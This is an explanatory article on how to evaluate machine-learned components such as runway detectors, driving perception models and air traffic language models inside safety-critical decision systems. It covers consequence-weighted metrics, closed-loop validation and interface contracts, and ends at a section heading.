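# Evaluating AI components inside safety-critical decision systems

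## What does it mean to evaluate an AI component inside a decision system?

Many decisions on which lives depend are made in several steps. A camera or radar takes measurements, software turns them into a description of the scene, another program or a written rule turns the description into a recommendation, and a person or an automatic controller acts on it. Engineers increasingly use machine-learned models in these systems, often to turn raw images or signals into a description, such as a pedestrian ahead of the car, a shadow on a scan, or a truck on a runway. Evaluating an AI component inside a decision system means finding out how the model affects the final decisions. This includes measuring how often the model is right, which is usually easier than measuring its effect on those decisions.

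A component is a part with defined inputs and outputs, such as a detector, a planner or a risk model. The decision system is all the components, rules and people that turn observations into an action. A downstream component comes later in the chain and uses what upstream components produce.

The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such harm. The study defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates for that use.

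The frequency and severity of incidents can move in opposite directions. A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected surface where aircraft land and take off, according to the standard definition quoted in *Deep4Air* (2020). *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that US incursions became slightly less frequent in 2025, while the most serious ones rose by 44%.

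### A landing aid as the running example

In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied an airborne system that watches for runway incursions and advises pilots who are about to land whether something is in the way. The team, which includes a Boeing researcher, worked with a camera-equipped Boeing aircraft and the company's own recordings of landings, some with ground vehicles on or near the runway.

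It has two software components. One is the detector, a neural network that takes each camera image and draws boxes around possible objects on or near the runway. It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the object very probably exists. Far out on the approach, a truck may fill only a few pixels, so many boxes are doubtful.

Downstream, the tracker joins boxes from successive images into tracks, one for each supposed object. It uses a method based on the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should appear next and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The tracker also has to determine when a series of boxes represents a real object. The simplest version opens a track once detections appear in a large enough share of the frames, and ignores the confidence scores. Other versions feed the scores into a sequential probability ratio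 test, which accumulates evidence for and against the object's existence until the balance crosses an upper or lower threshold. The tracker outputs a probability that the object exists. The pilot, who is part of the decision system, then either lands or goes around, breaking off the approach and climbing away.

On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, in *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, follows aircraft and vehicles on the ground and warns controllers of conflicts. Like the system in the Boeing example, it has to turn measurements into tracks and tracks into warnings, though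 it is a conventional system with no neural detector.

On the night of the deadly runway crash at LaGuardia Airport, the system that predicts runway conflicts gave no warning. Its replay showed two radar returns on the taxiway. But the vehicles were so close together that their returns kept merging and separating, and the software could not form a high-confidence track, according to a Federal Aviation Administration analysis reported by the aviation news outlet AIN (2026). The trucks had no transponders to identify them, and without reliable tracks the system predicted no conflict, according to CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message*. A controller called "stop" about twelve seconds before the impact, but a firefighter in the truck who heard the call did not know which vehicle it was for. A test of the radar alone might well have scored the two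 returns as successful detections.

### Accuracy, decision quality and contribution

Engineers can measure the runway detector's accuracy without a tracker, a pilot or an aircraft in flight. They run it on images in which people have marked every vehicle, then count the vehicles it missed and the boxes it drew around nothing. They can also check its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 will contain a real object. Without this check, engineers can't assume that a score between 0 and 1 is a probability.

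The answer holds only for conditions like those in the test images. Engineers call the conditions in which they intend a system or component to work its operational domain. For a driving system, this might be freeways in daytime and good weather. A system and its learned component can have different domains. An airliner lands at night, for instance, whether or not anyone trained the detector on night images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines the two domains separately, in line with the approach of Europe's aviation regulator. The operational domain can also differ from the conditions the training data covers. The National Academies' chapter on engineering treats gaps between the two as a main source of error, although their summary equates them. The chapter's distinction is more useful because designers commit to a domain, and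 the data may not cover all of it.

The expected harm or cost of the final outcome measures how good the system's decisions are. In the runway case, this includes landings on an occupied runway and needless go-arounds, which burn fuel and carry some risk of their own. Deglurkar and colleagues separate this measure from accuracy in their mathematical set-up. Each component *i* has an error *eᵢ*, which compares its output with the truth, while a cost *C(u)* depends on *u*, the output of the last component in the chain. A small *e₁* at the detector does not by itself guarantee a small *C(u)*.

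Suppose two detectors each miss a vehicle in one frame out of ten. The first detector's misses fall at random. The second finds the vehicle in every frame of nine landings but in no frame of the tenth, because low sun washes out the picture for the whole approach. Both get the same score on a set of labelled images. A tracker that needs detections in most frames is hardly affected by the first detector's misses, but with the second it misses one vehicle in ten completely.

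Measuring decision quality therefore requires running the whole chain, and it matters where the chain ends. Deglurkar and colleagues define the system as the software pipeline. In the runway case, they score it by the gap between the tracker's probability that an object exists and an estimate of the true probability, so the score covers the advice but not what a pilot does with it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) draws a wider boundary for power grids, railways and air traffic. It includes the decision environment, the human operator, the AI agent, the interface between the two, and a check on whether the final decision complies with standards. The wider boundary takes far more work to test, but it is the right one for any claim about safety, because good advice doesn't prevent an accident if the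 pilot misreads it.

Evaluation is expensive partly because of feedback. In a closed loop, the system's actions change what it observes next. If a car brakes, for example, its cameras record a different view a second later. Recorded data cannot reproduce this, because the recording stays the same whatever the software recommends. Deglurkar and colleagues treat each pass through their pipeline as open-loop, with a whole history of images as the input and one output at the end. This simplification is reasonable for advice about a truck on a runway, but less so once a pilot responds to the advice and the aircraft's approach changes.

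How much does the component contribute? A system can make excellent decisions that owe nothing to its AI. The contribution of a component is the change in decision quality when engineers add, remove or replace it and leave the rest of a stated system alone. With cost as the measure:

contribution = expected cost without the component − expected cost with it

The benefit of a landing aid depends on the rest of the system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in one landing out of 100,000, the control tower catches 99% of these cases, and the aid catches 90% of those the tower misses. The aid reduces the rate of landings with an undetected vehicle on the runway from one in 10 million to one in 100 million, which removes 0.09 such events per million landings. At an airport whose tower catches only 90% of cases, the same aid reduces the rate from one in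 a million to one in 10 million, which removes 0.9 events per million landings, ten times as many. If fog hides vehicles from both the tower and the aid's camera, the aid catches less than 90% of the cases the tower misses, and its benefit shrinks at both airports.

These figures can only come from comparing two versions of the system. Testing the detector on its own cannot produce them, and neither can counting accidents in the finished system. Deglurkar and colleagues make such a comparison for the tracker by running four tracker designs behind the same detector.

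### Verification and validation

The evaluation of an AI component has to fit into the established process of safety engineering. According to the National Academies, that process begins with hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong, the causes and the consequences. Engineers then assess the likelihood and severity of each risk, devise safeguards, write safety requirements, and design and build the system to meet them. Verification and validation follow, then maintenance and monitoring in service, along with any documents a certifying authority may want. Textbooks draw the core of the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right arm. The process is meant to catch mistakes early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix after the system is built.

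Of the two checks on the right arm, verification establishes that the engineers built the system to its specification, while validation establishes that the system is fit for its safety purpose. Suppose the landing aid must warn of any vehicle early enough for a go-around, with no more than a set number of false warnings, and the designers divide this target between detector and tracker. Testing the detector against its share of the target, on images not used in training, is verification. Finding out whether pilots who receive the advice stay off occupied runways is validation. The detector could pass its test and the system could still fail, for example because nobody writing the requirements considered where a pilot looks in the last seconds before touchdown. The sequence also doesn't require developers to compare the system with and without the detector, so they can complete every step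 without learning what the detector contributes.

### Where learned components strain the sequence

Verifying a component requires a specification of what it should do. A conventional component has a written specification that states what the output must be for each kind of input. But nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a truck. The National Academies observe that a set of training examples replaces the written specification for a learned component, and that this set is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image. To cover the gaps, designers rely on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes the resulting problem in aviation, where a certification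 framework that relies on written requirements does not suit components learned from data.

In finding 3-4, the committee's remedy is to specify how much data is needed and along which dimensions it must vary. For the runway detector, the dimensions might be distance, sun angle, rain, and the size and colour of vehicles. Designers train on increasingly large samples and plot accuracy against sample size. They use this graph, called a learning curve, to estimate how much data they would need to reach a given accuracy target. The target balances the cost of data, the errors that remain, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design, so it depends partly on the tracker that uses the detector's output.

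A data specification can set the training data, but it cannot determine what the component learns from it. The National Academies give the example of a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. More pictures of the same kind would have met a quantity requirement without correcting the fault.

Learned components also make mistakes at rates that safety engineers do not accept from other parts. According to Finding 3-1, this is because sensors capture the surroundings incompletely, as when one vehicle hides another, and because the models are statistical. The models tend to do worse on rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. The National Academies compare a 2019 network's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, which they describe as a common baseline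 for safety-critical systems. The network's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough, since mistakes per photograph and failures of a safety function are different units and the network is an old one. Better networks narrow the gap, but not by seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that designers must reach the target with a system whose learned parts cannot reach it alone. Additional sensors such as radar can help, as can components that report reliably when they are unsure.

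Such reports are useful only if something downstream acts on them. According to finding 3-2, a system that makes decisions based on the outputs of learned components should either hedge against the uncertainty or reduce it. A car with an unidentified object 100 metres ahead can slow down and get a better look as it approaches. The runway tracker does something similar when it waits for more frames before opening a track, but an aircraft on final approach has little time to wait.

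The last difficulty, covered in Finding 3-3, is open worlds, where new kinds of objects appear even while the system stays inside its operational domain. A detector trained on fire trucks and fuel tankers will eventually encounter a kind of vehicle that was not in its training data. The committee wants each learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm in such cases, but concedes that these detectors will never be perfect. A network learns only the features its training task required, so it may fail to distinguish familiar objects from one that is new in some other respect. Testing the alarm is also difficult, because engineers will want to train on any examples they collect of a new vehicle, which makes those examples useless for testing novelty detection.

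Under finding 3-3, the system in service therefore also needs an "outer loop" for detecting and characterising novelties, collecting data and retraining. Retraining one component can disrupt those around it. One of the trackers in the runway study looks up its probabilities in histograms that the researchers compiled from earlier data. If retraining changes how the detector assigns scores, those histograms no longer match the detector, and the tracker's output can get worse even though the detector has improved.

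## Why can a more accurate component fail to improve decisions?

The runway tracker's outdated histograms are one example of how replacing a component with a more accurate one can leave a system's decisions unchanged or make them worse. This can happen in several ways, the simplest of which does not depend on the rest of the chain.

### Average accuracy ignores consequences

Suppose a test set for the landing aid contains 1,000 objects, of which 50 are on the runway and 950 are beside it. Two detectors produce these results:

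| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects missed | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Share of all objects found | 98% | 96% |
| Missed on the runway | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Share of runway objects found | 80% | 96% |
| Missed beside the runway | 10 of 950 | 38 of 950 |

Detector A makes half as many mistakes as the other detector, so it ranks higher on average accuracy. But it misses five times as many of the objects that a landing aircraft could hit.

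Which detector is better depends on how serious each kind of miss is. If missing an object on the runway is *k* times as serious as missing one beside it, the weighted error totals are 10*k* + 10 for A and 2*k* + 38 for B, so B is better when *k* exceeds 3.5. Average accuracy treats both kinds of miss as equally serious (*k* = 1), which might suit a program that counts vehicles for an inventory. For a landing aid, *k* is far higher, and at *k* = 100 the totals are 1,010 for A and 238 for B.

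Misses beside the runway still matter, because a truck about to cross is beside the runway until it enters. A single boundary line is therefore a crude guide to danger. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as well as the tracker, which may make up for some misses but not others.

### Errors interact

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the other components do with it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. The system isn't safety-critical, but its chain of three learned components is easy to inspect. A visual detector lists words for what the photograph shows, each with a score. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

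One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector's list of words wrongly included "computer", and the system wrote the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After the researchers removed "computer" and gave the correct words full scores, the new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, although the photograph showed no such person.

Nushi and colleagues trace this to the language model, which rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and added a person wearing them instead. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) suggest that the correction also put more emphasis on "glasses", which scored only 0.63 in the original list. When improving a component's output makes the system's output worse, the behaviour is called non-monotonic error.

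Across 1,000 photographs, the effect was much weaker. Crowd workers judged 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. When workers corrected the detector's objects by hand, the figure rose to 69.1%. Correcting only its activities, such as "holding" or "riding", lowered the original figure to 57.1%, and correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting objects alone. These declines amount to about ten photographs in a thousand and could be chance. The study clearly shows that a correction can ruin a particular output, but on average a better detector helped substantially. A better reranker helped more, raising the figure to 73.6%, though the system's designers had not expected it to matter most.

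It can also be hard to tell which component caused an error. Another caption described a blender on top of a cake. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57 and the language model had ranked the sentence 108th out of 500, but the reranker selected it.

Kästner and colleagues compare this with tax software. If a programmer corrects the part that calculates income, the tax returns should not become less correct, although the change may expose an existing bug. Programmers can rely on this because each part has a specification. The captioning system's language model is a learned component and has no such specification. It has to handle imperfect word lists, but its designers never stated which imperfections it should tolerate.

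Components that work side by side can interact as well. Suppose a landing aid has a camera detector and a radar, each of which misses 10 vehicles in 100, but never the same ones. A tracker that accepts a report from either sensor finds all 100. Engineers then install a camera detector that misses only 5, but the radar misses those 5 too. The camera detector's error rate has halved, but the system now misses 5 vehicles instead of none. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of loss upstream compatibility error. It arises because the best version of one component depends on the errors of the others.

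A more accurate component may add little if its gains fall on cases that other components already handle. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) provides some evidence of this pattern by comparing deployed models in successive years. When one model improved, its gains fell mostly on cases that the other two already got right, and it made little progress on cases where all three failed. These models were not part of a common decision system, but engineers who add a second detector as a backup need it to work on the cases the first one misses.

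### Downstream components adapt to upstream flaws

A component trained on another's output adapts to that component's faults. If a detector always draws its boxes slightly too large, a planner trained on its output may leave too little room once a new detector draws them correctly. Wu and colleagues showed that retraining the planner whenever the detector changes does not always solve this problem.

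They consider an upstream model *v* that feeds a downstream model *w*. Engineers replace *v* with *v′*, which has a lower error on its own test, and retrain the downstream model to get *w′*. If *w′* still has a higher error than *w* did, the improvement is self-defeating. To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error, beyond what even the best possible system would make, into three parts:

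excess downstream error = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error

Upstream error is the loss that remains even if the downstream model makes the best possible use of *v*'s output. It can grow when the upstream test doesn't measure what the downstream task requires. For example, an image model may get better at separating cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same description, which leaves a downstream model unable to tell breeds apart.

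Downstream approximation error arises when the type of downstream model that the engineers chose cannot make the best use of *v*'s output. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model predicts a position for each example, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. Improving the upstream model moves the predicted positions closer to the truth, but the true boundary between the classes is curved. The old, less accurate positions happened to be easier to divide with a straight line.

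Downstream estimation error arises when a good model of the chosen type exists but training does not find it, usually for lack of data. The paper illustrates this with a downstream model that can draw curved boundaries but has only six training examples. After the upstream improvement, the best boundary has a more complicated shape, and six examples are too few to find it.

Wu and colleagues then used KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, to test the kind of system a self-driving car might use. An upstream model estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the images from two cameras. Closer objects have larger disparities, so the system can convert these shifts into a 3D cloud of points, which other models use to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers changed what the upstream model learned to minimise, which reduced its average disparity error from 1.28 to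 1.21. They then retrained the detectors and measured their average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and more of its reports are correct.

| 3D detection task and detector | Old disparity model | Improved disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
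| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, nearby training examples only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, nearby training examples only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse, probably because of errors in their input. The improved model was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the recordings are far away. The metric was misleading here, as it was with detectors A and B, because average disparity error gives weight to points that matter little for finding cars.

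The pedestrian result has a different explanation. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved model was more accurate, yet Point-RCNN lost almost seven points. Its training examples included distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had probably become noisier, which made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the improved disparity model helped both. However, only Frustum PointNet clearly improved on its score with the old disparity model and the full training set, since Point-RCNN reached 34.20, compared with 34.42 before.

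Every detector improved greatly when given perfect disparity. An engineer who tested only with perfect inputs would conclude that better disparity estimates help, and would be wrong about how much improvement is available.

The experiment's tables give one figure for each combination, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs, and the losses for cars are only about one point. The experiment measured detection accuracy, so it does not establish that a car would drive worse.

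Wu and colleagues left open whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream one less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) bears on a related case, in which a downstream developer trains an upstream model further. A constraint built in by the upstream developer may be lost in this training, and the downstream developer can even reverse it. But the constraint still forces a harsher trade-off between performance and the downstream developer's own goals.

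### Scores that weight errors by consequence

Plain accuracy gives every error the same weight. One way to address this is to build the consequences of errors into the score. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) does this for the perception software of self-driving cars, with a score from 0 to 1 that covers both object and lane detection.

For objects, it combines criticality, meaning how necessary it is to detect the object, with severity, meaning how badly a collision would hurt people. One ingredient of criticality is the time to collision in seconds, *TTC*:

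criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3(*TTC* − 2.5)))

This gives a criticality of about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian within five or six metres gets the full value of 1, since people on foot can change direction suddenly. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, which account for speed and, for pedestrians, age. The score multiplies criticality by severity for each object and gives extra weight to the worst cases, so that many good detections cannot outweigh one dangerous miss. It then combines the object score with the lane score, giving more weight to the worse of the two, and adjusts the result if, for example, a missed object lies in the lane the car has detected.

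The team tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents in the DeepAccident dataset and compared it with F1, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports). The mean F1 for objects was 0.974, while the mean EPSM score was 0.552, which is rated "bad" on the team's scale. Part of this difference comes from the lanes, as the object part of EPSM alone averaged 0.697. In one scenario, the software missed a car coming from the left on a collision course. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car approached, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

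The researchers generated the errors with statistical sensor models instead of using real detectors, and they chose scenes that all end in a collision. The results therefore show how the score behaves, not how safe any product is. The results also depend heavily on the formula. The same group's older score, from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020), gave the object detections an average of 0.510, compared with 0.697 from the new object score.

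In air traffic control, pilots read radio instructions back so that controllers can catch mistakes. Confusing two flight numbers may change only a character or two, but it can send the wrong aircraft into a climb. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models that interpret these exchanges. For the study, 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. Flight numbers, runways and altitudes received a weight of 1.0, headings 0.8, radio frequencies 0.4, and the name of the next controller 0.2.

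The main score for an instruction is a weighted geometric mean:

score = exp( Σ *wᵢ* log(ε + *mᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ* )

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of item *i*, *mᵢ* is 1 if the model extracted the item correctly and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Correct items barely compensate for a wrong one in this formula, unlike in an ordinary weighted average. For an instruction with a flight number, a heading, a controller and a frequency, missing the frequency gives 0.83 on the ordinary average and 0.15 on the geometric score. Missing the heading gives 0.67 and 0.02.

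Eight models processed 500 real transmissions that five controllers had labelled. The best, gpt-5.4, had an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. The models' order also differed between the two measures. gpt-4o-mini was slightly ahead of claude-haiku-4.5 on F1 (0.647 to 0.634) but well behind on the geometric score (0.338 to 0.431). The team ran these tests in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

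The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks. A geometric mean can't exceed an ordinary average with the same weights, so some gap will appear whenever a model makes mistakes. The controllers' weights account for little of the gap, since weighting every item equally changes gpt-5.4's score only from 0.541 to 0.530. Conditions such as "after passing RIVER" account for a large part, and making them optional raises the score to 0.713. The scoring also requires an exact match. Models often attached a heading to the wrong piece of text, which counts as a miss, but gpt-5.4 preserved the number itself in 86 of 93 cases. Some errors that lower the score might therefore have no operational consequence.

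In a separate test, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 pilot readbacks was correct and, if not, how dangerous the error was. On correctness, gpt-4o-mini scored 79.4% and qwen-plus 77.8%. But gpt-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of all cases, compared with 4.9% for qwen-plus. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the model that underestimates danger about nine times as often. The readbacks contained artificial errors in fixed proportions, so these percentages do not estimate how the models would perform on a live frequency.

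Chang and colleagues also used the weights to emphasize critical items when training one small model, qwen3-8b. Its geometric score reached 0.686, compared with 0.515 under ordinary training. However, the weighted version went through the training data three times and the ordinary version only twice, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

### Do these scores predict what happens in a closed loop?

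Neither Gamerdinger and colleagues' EPSM nor Chang and colleagues' air traffic control benchmark has been validated in a closed-loop test. Chang and colleagues compared their score with controllers' ratings of 200 model outputs and found a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for F1. This is useful evidence that their score is closer than F1 to expert opinion, but the controllers rated only text, so the study didn't measure how the outputs would affect aircraft.

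Other components in the system can also change the result greatly. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, used recordings from Singapore's Changi Airport. The risk-weighted score for gpt-4o-mini fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to 0.07 on transcripts from a speech recogniser. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that control tasks need more dynamic tests than the text exams researchers have used to assess language models.

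Driving research has more direct evidence. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in the same driving system, running each on 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. In absolute terms, plain average precision had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions and 0.81 with the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The system usually drove better with more accurate detectors, so failures of the kind Wu and colleagues found are exceptions.

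Giving more weight to nearby objects, a simple form of consequence weighting, raised the metric's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The researchers attribute this to the weighting favouring cautious cars that cover less of the route. More elaborate metrics, which measure how far detection errors change the planner's intended path, correlated less well with both outcomes than plain average precision did.

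All 16 detectors worked with the same planner, and half of them were versions saved midway through training. A wide range of detector quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain, but such a correlation is little help in choosing between two good detectors with similar scores.

How well a planner's score on recordings predicts its closed-loop driving depends heavily on the metric. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners that other teams had tested both on recordings and in closed-loop simulation. Among seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the recorded path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. Among eight planners, a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. The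 collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it.

The planner with the best collision score, SafeDrive, came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that their test protocol reports slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found even weaker correlations between recorded and closed-loop tests than earlier studies had. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain improved the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator.

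The closed-loop driving score combines safety and progress, so a metric can predict the score well but predict collisions poorly. To validate EPSM, researchers would need to repeat the experiment by Schreier and colleagues with real detectors and several planners, and report collisions and their severity separately from progress.

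## What must an interface contract between components say?

An interface contract states explicitly what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For the captioning system's language model, a contract would have stated which faulty word lists the model had to tolerate, which the system's designers never did.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* stands for the assumptions and *G* for the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if *G* holds whenever *A* holds. When an assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. For example, if a detector's contract assumes a clean lens, the detector can miss every pedestrian when the lens is muddy and still satisfy the contract. A component can therefore satisfy a contract with many assumptions and be of little use.

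Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The brakes take half a second to respond, during which the car covers 7.5 metres. They then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs another 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, or 30 metres in all. With these invented figures, the two components might have the following contracts:

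| Component | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, clean lens, pedestrian in the lane by the time the car is 60 metres away | Reports the pedestrian before the car is 40 metres away |
| Braking controller | Dry road, speed of at most 15 metres per second, report arrives at least 30 metres from the pedestrian | Car stops before it reaches the pedestrian |

Composing the two contracts gives a contract for the components working together. The detector's guarantee satisfies the braking controller's assumption about the report, with 10 metres to spare, so the combined contract omits that assumption and keeps the others. It guarantees that the car stops in time, assuming daylight, a clean lens, a dry road, a speed of at most 15 metres per second and a pedestrian who is in the lane early enough. In general, the joint assumptions, together with either component's guarantee,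 must imply the other component's assumptions.

The last assumption excludes a child who runs out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. If the car hits that child, both components have still satisfied their contracts. Composition puts the excluded case in writing, so a safety engineer can object to it, but it doesn't solve the problem.

When components form a closed loop, their guarantees can depend on each other. The brakes may need steady reports from the camera, for instance, while the camera needs a car that doesn't lurch. Engineers usually avoid circular reasoning by making each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier.

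Engineers can replace a component with another if the new component's contract refines the old one. A contract (*A′*, *G′*) refines (*A*, *G*) if *A′* holds in every case where *A* holds, and *G′* implies *G* in all those cases. The new component then assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. If a new detector also works at night and reports pedestrians by 50 metres, its contract refines the one in the table, and engineers can install it without analysing the brakes again. If it reports by 55 metres but only detects people taller than 1.4 metres, its contract does not refine the one in the table, however good its average accuracy is.

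A contract that limited the error at each distance could have let engineers spot the long-range weakness of Wu and colleagues' improved disparity model before retraining anything. However, refinement protects only the properties written in the contract. For example, a planner trained on boxes that are always slightly too large may depend on that flaw, which nobody will have listed as a guarantee.

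The quotient is the least demanding contract that a missing part can satisfy while the whole system still meets its target, given the contracts of the existing parts. With the brakes described above, the missing part is a detector that has to report pedestrians by the time they are 30 metres away. If the company wants to drive at 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and 40 metres while braking, so the detector has to report pedestrians by 50 metres. The existing detector guarantees only 40 metres, so it no longer meets the requirement even though it is unchanged.

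No learned detector finds every pedestrian, so a realistic guarantee includes a probability. Such guarantees are harder to combine than the absolute ones in this example.

### Clauses for a learned component

The braking contracts contain a distance and a few conditions, but a contract for a learned component needs more. *Robustness by Design* (Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev, 2025), a paper from the company Next Step Fusion, gives a fuller list for controlling fusion power plants. Its main example is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in a ring. The plasma can be in a low-confinement or high-confinement state, depending on how well it keeps its heat, and the controller needs information about which state it is in.

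In this design, two models can supply the answer. A learned classifier uses detailed temperature and pressure profiles and is precise when the instruments work well and the training data cover the situation. A physics-based model uses coarser but more reliable profiles. It is less precise in steady operation but is valid over a wider range of conditions. The contract determines which model the controller uses at any moment.

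Glukhov and colleagues consider three elements of an interface contract essential. The first is a domain of applicability. Physicists usually know where the approximations in a physics-based model stop being valid, but a learned model has no clear limit because its training data get sparser gradually, so engineers have to set one, such as a permitted range of inputs or a maximum uncertainty. The second is a rule for fallback and handover. If the inputs leave the permitted range or the uncertainty gets too high, control passes to the physics-based model and ultimately to simple safeguards. The third is accountability, meaning that engineers can trace each control action to the module that produced it. Uncertainty estimates and flags for invalid or out-of-domain outputs provide the information needed to apply these rules.

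The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements, proposes no thresholds, and doesn't test whether the handover keeps the plasma stable. The physics-based model also has limits, so a situation that confuses the classifier may be outside the domains of both models. A handover triggered by low confidence works only if the classifier's confidence drops when it is wrong. But the proposal covers what the system does after a component stops being reliable, which accuracy tests leave out.

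For the runway detector from the landing-aid example, a contract might contain these clauses, again with invented figures:

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning and units | Each box marks a vehicle or aircraft on the runway or within 20 metres of it, with coordinates in pixels |
| Timing | The output arrives within 0.1 seconds and includes the time at which the camera took the image |
| Operational domain | Daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, aircraft less than 3 kilometres from the runway |
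| Error bounds | The detector finds 95% of vehicles and never misses the same vehicle in more than five consecutive images |
| Uncertainty | Among boxes with a score near 0.8, between 75% and 85% contain a real object |
| Behaviour on failure | If the lens is dirty or the sun blinds the camera, the output is "unknown" instead of an empty list |
| Who acts then | The tracker stops giving advice, the display shows that the aid is off, and the pilot relies on the tower and on looking out |

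The contract limits consecutive misses because a detector could meet a 95% detection rate and still miss a vehicle for a whole landing. It includes a clause on failure because an empty list could mean either a clear runway or a blinded camera, and the tracker can't distinguish them unless the detector sends a separate signal.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for cars and drones that use large pretrained models. It adds a shared vocabulary of objects, coordinate systems, and provenance (a record of where an output came from). It also recommends that engineers number contract versions and update the contracts along with the model, its training data and its operational domain. A version number would show engineers, for example, that the runway tracker's histograms no longer match a retrained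 detector.

Zheng and colleagues are careful to call such contracts documentation. If a contract includes the claim that a detector "finds 95% of vehicles", someone still has to produce evidence that it does so under the stated assumptions.

### A valid output can still be wrong

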